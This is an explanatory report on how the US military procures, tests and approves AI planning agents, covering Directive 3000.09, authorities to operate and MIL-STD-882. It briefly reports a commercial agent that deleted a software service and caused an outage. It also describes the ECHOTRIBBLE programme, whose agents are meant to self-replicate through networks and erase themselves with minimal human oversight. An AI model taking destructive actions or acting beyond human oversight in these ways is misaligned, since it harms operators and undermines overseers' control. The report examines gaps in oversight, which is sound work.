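# Military AI agents that plan over long horizons: how they are bought, tested and approved, and who certifies their safety

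## What is a long-horizon planning agent, and which ones are armed forces buying?

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. It uses tools such as databases and simulators, and it keeps a memory of what it has done. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent takes an instruction such as "keep this readiness report current" and works out which sources to open, in what order, and when to check them again. Long-horizon planning means working towards a goal through many dependent steps, over hours, days or longer, without being told each step.

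Armed forces want such agents chiefly for command and control, the work a commander and staff do to direct forces, such as building a picture of the situation, comparing options, and moving units and supplies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, an agent for force allocation, in one of its five hypothetical scenarios. The agent tracks the status and readiness of units across a theatre, the whole region of a campaign. It queries reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks on its own initiative. When a unit finishes a task, takes losses or becomes free, the agent proposes a new assignment without waiting for a request. When more units arrive, it starts making recommendations about them too. It sends its proposals to the commander and does not give orders itself.

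Suppose an engineer battalion finishes a bridge a day early. The agent reads the report, checks the battalion's fuel and repair records, finds a brigade further east that is short of engineers, and proposes moving the battalion there. The commander agrees. The move ties up trucks, so the agent has to revise its ammunition plan. If a fuel figure was wrong on the first day, the error affects everything the agent proposes on the third.

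### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels at which to assess whether this technology works. The model is the trained AI system that interprets text, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, tools and the control loop that repeatedly calls the model and divides up the work. The deployed system is one or more agents, the people who operate them and the organisation around them.

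A different organisation may supply each level. In Thunderforge, a US planning project, Microsoft provides the language model, the contractor Scale AI provides the agent software, and the staffs of two American military commands are the first users. A buyer can infer little about the agent from a good score for the model, because the agent can still fail by querying the wrong database or relying on an outdated note from the previous week. An agent that works well can still perform badly in a headquarters where the night shift does not know what the day shift told it.

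Installing an agent also changes how a headquarters makes decisions. Richard and colleagues point out that when an agent picks its own sources, it takes over part of the decision, because its choice determines what information reaches the commander. The force-allocation agent never orders a battalion to move, but if it does not query the repair depot, the commander may never learn that half the battalion's vehicles are out of service.

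### How long is a long horizon?

Measuring an agent's horizon requires knowing how long the task would take a skilled person and how often the agent completes it correctly. Military officials have mostly published the time saved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that staff were cutting a two-week task to three hours (Defense One, *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, 2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026).

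The most recent and most specific figure comes from Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. In November 2026 he described an agent that his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. None of these accounts gives an error rate or says how often a person had to step in and restart the work. They show that agents now take on jobs that would take people weeks, but not that an agent can run alone for weeks and produce a correct result.

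The missing error rate matters because even small error rates compound over a long plan. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must succeed, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a plan of 20 steps succeeds about 82 per cent of the time and a plan of 100 steps about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the 100-step plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure, and real agents break both assumptions. They sometimes catch their own mistakes, but they also feed each output into the next step, so one early mistake can affect everything after it. Testers should therefore judge the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and actions in one run. Two runs from the same starting point can produce quite different trajectories.

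Some critics think the limit is more basic than an error rate. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, has argued from complexity theory that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token (roughly, each word fragment) it processes. According to the account of his argument in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a model will therefore invent answers when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. The argument is weaker for an agent than for a model alone, because an agent can pass a routing problem to an ordinary program that solves it exactly. It still applies to whatever the model must work out for itself, including which problem to pass on.

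### Six acts that public debate runs together

When an official says that a system has "been through testing", they may mean any of six acts: testing, evaluation, the decision to field, certification, authority to operate or risk acceptance. Richard and colleagues distinguish the first three and note that someone outside the test organisation usually makes the decision to field. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each act for the force-allocation agent.

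| Act | What it consists of | For the force-allocation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Producing data on how the system behaves under stated conditions | A team runs the agent 200 times on a simulated theatre and logs every proposal |
| Evaluation | Judging those data against criteria | Analysts decide whether enough of the proposals respected fuel limits |
| Certification | A named authority's formal statement that the system meets stated requirements for a stated use | An authority states that the agent meets the requirements for proposing moves of supply units |
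| Authority to operate | An official's decision to accept the cyber-security risk of running the system on a government network | The agent may connect to the readiness databases |
| Risk acceptance | An authorised official's signed decision to field the system despite a known remaining hazard | An official signs for the hazard that some unit reports are six hours old |
| Fielding decision | Putting the system into operational use after weighing test evidence against need, cost and time | The theatre headquarters starts using it |

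An official can field a system that evaluated poorly if the need is urgent enough, and a system can hold an authority to operate even if nobody has checked the quality of its advice. People still confuse these judgments. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes commercial agents going out of control, including an Amazon agent that deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage. A department official responded to such worries by saying that the tool's authority to operate on the Pentagon's network shows it "meets rigorous security controls" for handling information. That may well be true, but those controls protect data. Test and evaluation staff are responsible for judging whether an agent gives a good estimate of the trucks an operation needs, and another official in the article praised their work on the reliability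 of AI workflows.

A force-allocation agent is hard to assess for security because it can produce output more sensitive than any of its inputs. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, in which a system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, all properly protected. Asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system combines the datasets into an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. An official who approves the network connection by looking at the inputs would underrate the sensitivity of the output. Lee's company sells security products, but the concern doesn't depend on his word, since a force-allocation agent is built to infer readiness across a theatre.

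### What the Pentagon is buying

The main American projects differ in how close the agent comes to a decision about using force. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates defences against drones, uses the agents furthest from such decisions. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) describes agents that sort test data to help officials decide which equipment to buy. Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, the director, can ask for a radar that detects small drones at one to four kilometres for under $15,000 and receive a table that ranks the tested products by performance. The agents do not task units or direct weapons. Ross said that the output is only as good as the data, but he did not say which model does the ranking or how his staff check it.

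GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, has by far the most users. The department unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026, while a dispute over contract terms kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The agents arrived in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing in plain language what they want. The launch notice, Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, promised agents that perform multi-step tasks and that colleagues can share, with no coding required. ("Department of War" is the name that President Trump gave the Department of Defense by executive order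 in 2025. Only Congress can change the legal name.)

By mid-April, personnel had built over 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions, Breaking Defense reports. That is about 11 sessions per agent, so many must be experiments that people tried a few times and dropped. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page Google sponsored in November, puts the total above half a million. That figure comes from Google, which sells the tool.

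Some of the most popular GenAI.mil agents draft routine staff papers, while others analyse imagery, financial data or strategy documents. The staff papers include the "staff estimate", a formal account of what an operation would require, so an agent that drafts one comes close to campaign planning. A person is supposed to review each draft, so the agents' role is to advise and prepare. The department has published no breakdown of what the agents do or how often they err, and it may not have one. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

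Thunderforge is the purchase that most resembles the force-allocation agent. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced the prototype contract on 5 March 2025. The contract went to Scale AI, working with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users are the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and the stated purposes include campaign development, "theater-wide resource allocation" and strategic assessment (Defense One, 2025). According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, the agents simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. They advise planners, and nothing in the announcement gives them authority to assign tasks to units.

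Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the agents do this. Scale AI's own account, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), uses the future tense, saying that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to stress-test a plan. A later Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, cites results from the two commands but includes no test report. Even if planning is faster, the plans may not be better. The department did not disclose the contract's value, but in May 2026 it awarded Scale AI a separate $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*).

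Agent Network comes closest to the use of force. The Department of War (2026) listed it in its January AI strategy as one of seven priority projects, with a scope running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The department formally launched the project on 25 June. Its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The release credits Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and a newer firm called Lumbra. First uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's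 *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

The department describes Agent Network as advisory, saying that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Under that wording, an agent could still find and rank targets for a person to choose from. The wording also does not settle whether an agent may pass an approved order to a unit, which the program's scope could cover because it extends to "execution". The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not say who would do the testing or what criteria they would use. It also did not disclose the value of the contracts or the names of the models used.

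Agents that act on their own are so far confined to cyber operations. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme for agents that would enter an adversary's network, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves, all with "minimal human oversight". It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists. Eubank said that people at Army Cyber Command still supervise all of the agents' work, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do alone.

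## Which approvals must a military AI agent pass in the United States, and who gives them?

Before an American headquarters can use an AI agent in operations, one official must decide to buy it and another must allow it to run on a military network. If the agent is part of a weapon, lawyers must review it too, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons. The department calls Agent Network advisory, and that label largely determines which of these approvals a planning agent needs.

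### The decision to buy

Every purchase needs an official to commit the money. The acquisition pathway, which is the set of rules the purchase follows, determines what that official must see first.

The most demanding pathway is for major programmes such as ships and aircraft. A senior acquisition official, called the milestone decision authority, examines the requirements, cost estimates and a test plan before approving the start of formal development at Milestone B. The software pathway is less demanding. Its decision authority approves a statement of what users need and a strategy for buying and testing the software, and the team then releases new versions in short cycles.

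A prototype agreement is faster still. Procurement lawyers call it an "other transaction" because Congress exempted it from most procurement regulations. An agreements officer signs it after the buying office has judged a company's proposal. The Defense Innovation Unit, which bought Thunderforge, mainly uses these agreements. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) reports that under Project Replicator, a drone programme, the Pentagon awarded prototype contracts as little as 110 days after the initial concept, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. Schmidt and Guertin, who both used to run the Pentagon's operational test office, warn that the department can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

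The Pentagon can also buy access to an existing commercial service, like the models on GenAI.mil. A contracting officer signs the contract, and mostly sees the price, the terms and the vendor's description of the product. The government has no development phase to inspect because the company has already developed the product.

Officials can tailor or waive the department's own acquisition rules on any of these routes, but they can waive a requirement set by Congress only if the law allows it.

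The services also buy AI differently. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the Army tends to buy AI as a component of an existing vehicle or aircraft programme, so the platform's needs shape the test plan. This approach suits a targeting aid in a tank better than a theatre headquarters agent, which has no platform. The Air Force has a structured but informal guidebook for buying AI, and programme offices follow it inconsistently.

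A newer purchasing model puts more weight on performance in the field. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which has a small Pentagon office coordinate purchases of autonomous systems and prototype a new way to buy them, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its leaders wrote in October that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The project covers drones and robots, and it is unclear whether it would also cover planning software for a headquarters.

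### The authority to operate

Before an agent can run on a government network, an authorising official must grant it an authority to operate. This official is usually a senior person in the organisation responsible for the system. They read a description of the system and its security controls, an assessor's findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses. They then accept the remaining cyber-security risk, accept it with conditions, or refuse. Nobody normally waives this step outright, but an authorising official can rely on work another organisation has already done, a practice called reciprocity.

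Courtney puts the routine wait for approval at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army has an extra difficulty, because an authority for its office cloud doesn't carry over to the disconnected devices soldiers use in the field. A force-allocation agent cleared for a headquarters in Germany would need a separate assessment before it could run at a forward command post.

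Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a worse figure in the summer of 2026, saying the process could take as long as two years, by which time the software or model is out of date. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes the department's response, a pilot in which AI agents carry out compliance tasks and write the required documents, which people now type by hand. Stanley gave no figures for the time saved or for errors in the documents.

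The pilot should help with delays caused by writing paperwork, but less with delays caused by checking that the controls exist and work. If an agent writes that a system encrypts its logs and nobody checks, the authorising official accepts a risk without knowing what it is. The Pentagon already treats AI-generated code as unverified input under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. It would make sense to treat AI-written security paperwork as unverified too.

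### The legal review of weapons

A plan to acquire, buy or modify a weapon triggers a legal review. The military department that wants the weapon must make sure that its lawyers carry one out. They look at what the weapon does and how the force intends to use it, and they must address whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. The duty comes from department policy. (Many other countries do similar reviews under Article 36 of a treaty that the United States has not joined.)

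These reviews may get quicker. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It calls for lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If tests show low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim approvals before the paperwork is finished. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

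The memorandum covers only counter-drone equipment, but one provision shows how the department thinks about software that supports a weapon. The provision exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. A planning agent is in much the same position as a sensor, because lawyers are asked to review the missile but not the software that suggested moving the missile battery.

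### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

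Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from across the department supports these officials and, when asked, advises the services on whether a weapon needs the review.

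In the development review, the three officials verify that the design keeps each engagement within the time and area that the commander intends. A weapon that can't do that must stop or ask the operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that tests have shown how the system performs under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and how quickly engineers can reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. They also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon.

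Formal development begins at Milestone B or, outside major programmes, after the preliminary design review. A weapon built around a finished commercial product may have passed both points before the Pentagon sees it, and would then face only the fielding review. Fielding means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use by any route. It does not include tests, exercises or experiments. Project Agincourt can therefore try an autonomous weapon in an exercise without passing the fielding review, but must pass it before collecting the evidence of combat performance that its leaders want.

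The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only that review. The directive sets out the testing requirements and the military departments' duty to conduct a legal review elsewhere, so on a plain reading both still apply after a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) has nonetheless urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent.

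### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't contain that phrase.

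The reviewers examine the design, the controls and the training. A commander may be exercising enough judgment without seeing each target, for example by setting an area, a two-hour window and a type of target, and understanding how the weapon will choose within those limits. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

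There is no formal or agreed definition of how much human judgment is appropriate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles has seconds to respond, and following a rule suited to a slow strike on a bridge could get the ship sunk. But without a threshold, the test is hard to fail, and two panels could reach opposite decisions on the same weapon without either misreading the directive.

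The directive's protection of human judgment "over the use of force" covers a commander's judgment about engaging a target, but mostly not the many earlier judgments that put a battalion within range of it. In the development review, officials also consider human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon". They can therefore consider a planning agent as part of the context in which a weapon is used, but they are approving the weapon, not the agent.

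The Pentagon's newer targeting doctrine is in tension with its public assurances. In April 2026 the department revised its doctrine on how forces choose targets, and the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage comes from a chapter on the future, and doctrine doesn't approve any particular system. Still, an agent that starts an action while a person watches is much closer to the directive's definition of autonomy than one that waits for an instruction.

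### Testing demands and exemptions

The directive's testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whatever the acquisition pathway. Each system must go through verification and validation, which means checking that it meets its specification and that it does the job users need. It must also go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. (Which offices run the tests is a separate matter, as are the standards for system safety.)

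Some of these rules depend on being able to list a system's operating states. After the first operational tests, every new state needs further testing, and changes to the "state transition matrix", which records which states the system can move between, may require a new operational test of the whole system. A drone that can launch, transit, search, attack and return has five states, so its matrix has 25 entries, and a test team can work through them. A planning agent's state includes everything in its memory, much of it ordinary prose, so nobody can write out its matrix.

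The exemptions work at two levels. Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review but must still meet the rest of the directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, with an operator supervising
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The directive does not apply to other systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The cyber exemption covers ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army programme for agents that would spread through an enemy network with minimal human oversight. Some of the most independent agents the American military is known to be pursuing therefore need no review under its main policy on autonomous weapons.

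For planning agents, the relevant exemption is the one for systems that are not weapons. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary, which covers a weapon together with the related equipment and services it needs to be self-sufficient. A planning agent is hard to describe as part of a rocket battery that can fire perfectly well with the agent switched off, but the argument for including it is much stronger if the launchers accept targets only from the agent. Just Security concluded that it is unclear where AI that plans and executes multi-step actions fits in the Pentagon's definitions.

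A planning tool that the directive doesn't cover must still follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. An official of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a 2021 memo, not a binding instruction. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

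### Is the 2023 directive still current?

The 2023 text revised a 2012 policy. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review into a usable procedure, with a flowchart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued it. Anyone preparing a submission should check for a newer text before relying on the three signatures and the exemptions described above.

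### What the January 2026 strategy changes

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, which made Agent Network a priority, also aims to speed up approvals. Courtney reports its main provisions. The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles to higher officials. The chief digital and AI officer must get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a vendor. The officer also gains power to speed up reciprocity between authorities to operate. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a funding review.

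The memorandum also justifies the hurry on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, as it does in AI research, or getting departments to agree, as it does in office language. Either way, the memorandum expects officials to accept some imperfection in return for speed. Stanley described a similar approach to fielding, which is to get a product to 80 per cent, find out what is broken, fix it and repeat.

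The 30-day target doesn't fit the current approvals, because an authority to operate can take three months. Courtney thinks the board will be of limited help, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise. He would prefer a standing certification process, so that one service could accept another's approved model by default.

Frequent model changes also complicate the senior review. An approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. Replacing a language model with its successor may or may not meet that threshold, since the new model might behave almost identically on the approved tasks or plan quite differently. The service that owns the weapon would first have to decide this each time a new model arrived.

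It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board could waive Directive 3000.09 itself. Taken literally, "non-statutory requirements" would include the directive, which is department policy and not an act of Congress. But the directive reserves the waiver for the deputy secretary, and a general power to remove barriers is a weak basis for overriding a specific rule about lethal force. If the board could waive the directive, it could remove the need for all three officials' signatures, including that of the official who set up the board.

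Congress has pushed for more governance. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days. It also requires a cross-functional team to write a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and test procedures. The board cannot waive these requirements because they are statutory. Courtney complains that neither the act nor the memorandum explains how the services can meet the demands of both at once.

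### The same agent in three roles

If the force-allocation agent from the previous section only drafts options, it needs a purchase decision and an authority to operate. For example, it might propose moving an engineer battalion, and a staff officer would write the order. Because the agent is not a weapon, neither the weapons lawyers nor the three senior officials have to review it.

If the agent prepares the order and sends it to the battalion when the commander clicks once, practice changes a lot, because nobody rewrites the order and a hurried commander may barely read it. The approvals hardly change, though the authorising official should review the security case again, since the agent can now send messages on a command network as well as read from one. An order to move engineers is not a use of force, and Directive 3000.09 has no category for software that commands people. Even if the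 order is to attack, the soldiers who receive it still select and engage the target, so the agent probably remains outside the directive.

In the third role, the agent assigns targets to weapons. If an operator selects each target and the agent only matches it to a launcher, the system looks semi-autonomous and needs a legal review and the directive's testing, but not the senior review. The same holds if the agent ranks potential targets and the operator makes a real choice among them. If the agent selects the targets and the weapons fire without further intervention, the agent and weapons together form an autonomous weapon system and need senior approval, unless they fit an exemption such as supervised defence of a base against incoming drones.

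| Approval | Drafts options | Issues orders after one click | Assigns targets to weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition decision | Required | Required | Required; the programme should also document any exemption from senior review |
| Authority to operate | Required | Required, with a new look at the agent's permission to send orders | Required, including the links to weapons |
| Legal review of weapons | Not normally | Not normally | Required if the agent forms part of the weapon system |
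| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No | Probably not | Required if the agent selects targets and no exemption applies; not required if an operator selects them |
| Signature for the planning behaviour itself | None | None | None; the senior review covers engagements |

A headquarters could move the agent from one column to the next by changing its permissions, without buying anything new. The directive partly addresses this for weapons, since theatre commanders need the senior approvals before they use or modify an exempt system in ways its exemption does not cover. It has no equivalent rule for an agent that moves from drafting options to issuing orders, because it does not apply to either activity.

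None of the four approvals requires anyone to certify that the agent plans well over many steps. An acquisition official could make that a condition of purchase, and a good official would. The closest current policy is NSPM-11, which requires the national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is very close to what a commander would want to know about a planning agent. The memorandum doesn't name an official who must certify that a particular system is steerable. It does order the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and an official could eventually base such a certification on those methods.

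## How does a military safety certificate work, and where would a planning agent fit?

American defence programmes manage accident risk through an engineering discipline called system safety, set out in the military standard MIL-STD-882. Engineers list what could go wrong, rate how severe and how likely each accident would be, and reduce the risk. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk, with larger risks requiring a more senior official. This process usually produces a signed risk acceptance rather than a certificate, though some safety offices also issue certificates. The Navy's ordnance safety office, for example, follows the standard when it certifies weapons.

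The current version of MIL-STD-882 is revision E, as amended on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed it as the newest in June 2026. The amendment added civilian harm to the safety reviews of future weapons. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one. The method and tables below come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text before the amendment, so a programme should check them against the amended version.

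The standard binds a contractor only if the contract calls for it. It is not publicly known whether the Thunderforge or Agent Network contracts do.

### From hazard to signature

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. This definition suits accidents better than bad decisions. If a planning agent routes heavy vehicles over a bridge that can't carry them and the bridge collapses, that is plainly a mishap. But if the agent sends a brigade too few trucks and the brigade loses a battle, safety engineers would probably not record a mishap, even though people died because of the plan. Much of what a commander fears from a planning agent therefore falls outside this safety method.

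For each hazard, engineers first choose a severity category. Meeting any one of the criteria is enough, and environmental damage counts as well.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
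| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

They then choose a probability level, and the two ratings together give the level of risk. The numerical bands are guidance, and a programme may use others if it documents them.

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
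|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that engineers have removed. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

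Before it can apply the bands, the programme must decide how to count accidents, for example per flight hour, per missile firing or over the life of one vehicle. Suppose one in every 10,000 orders from a planning agent causes a bridge to collapse. The probability per order is Remote, so the risk is Serious. But a headquarters that issues 200 orders a day will issue 6,000 in a 30-day campaign. If the orders are independent, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The probability per campaign is therefore Frequent, and the risk is High.

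Programmes must reduce risk in a set order of preference. The first choice is to design the hazard out, for example by taking the choice of route away from the agent. The second is a design change that makes the accident rarer or milder. The third is an engineered safety feature, such as an ordinary program that blocks a move if a vehicle weighs more than the bridge's rating. Warnings come fourth. Procedures, such as telling staff officers to check the bridges themselves, come last, along with training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on these last measures alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

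An official must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people to it, including in tests. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a military service or agency. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users, similar in rank to the official accepting the risk, must also formally agree.

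Organisations can adjust the risk scale with approval. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one test complex, lets the complex's commander accept High risks. It also relabels Serious risks as Medium and lets lower-level officials accept them. The meaning of "medium risk" therefore depends on which organisation's scale is used.

The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the process aims at acceptable risk. Acceptable risk is whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept. This is sensible for an army, which can't avoid danger, but a signature then shows only that an official of the right rank agreed to the risk. Judging whether the system is safe requires looking at the evidence the official saw.

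### How the standard treats software

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will fail because people have tested and used many bolts. Software is usually written for one application and has no such history, so the standard doesn't rely on a failure probability for it. Instead, engineers rate how much control the software has and combine that rating with the severity of a possible accident to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

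| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
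| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls no safety-significant hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

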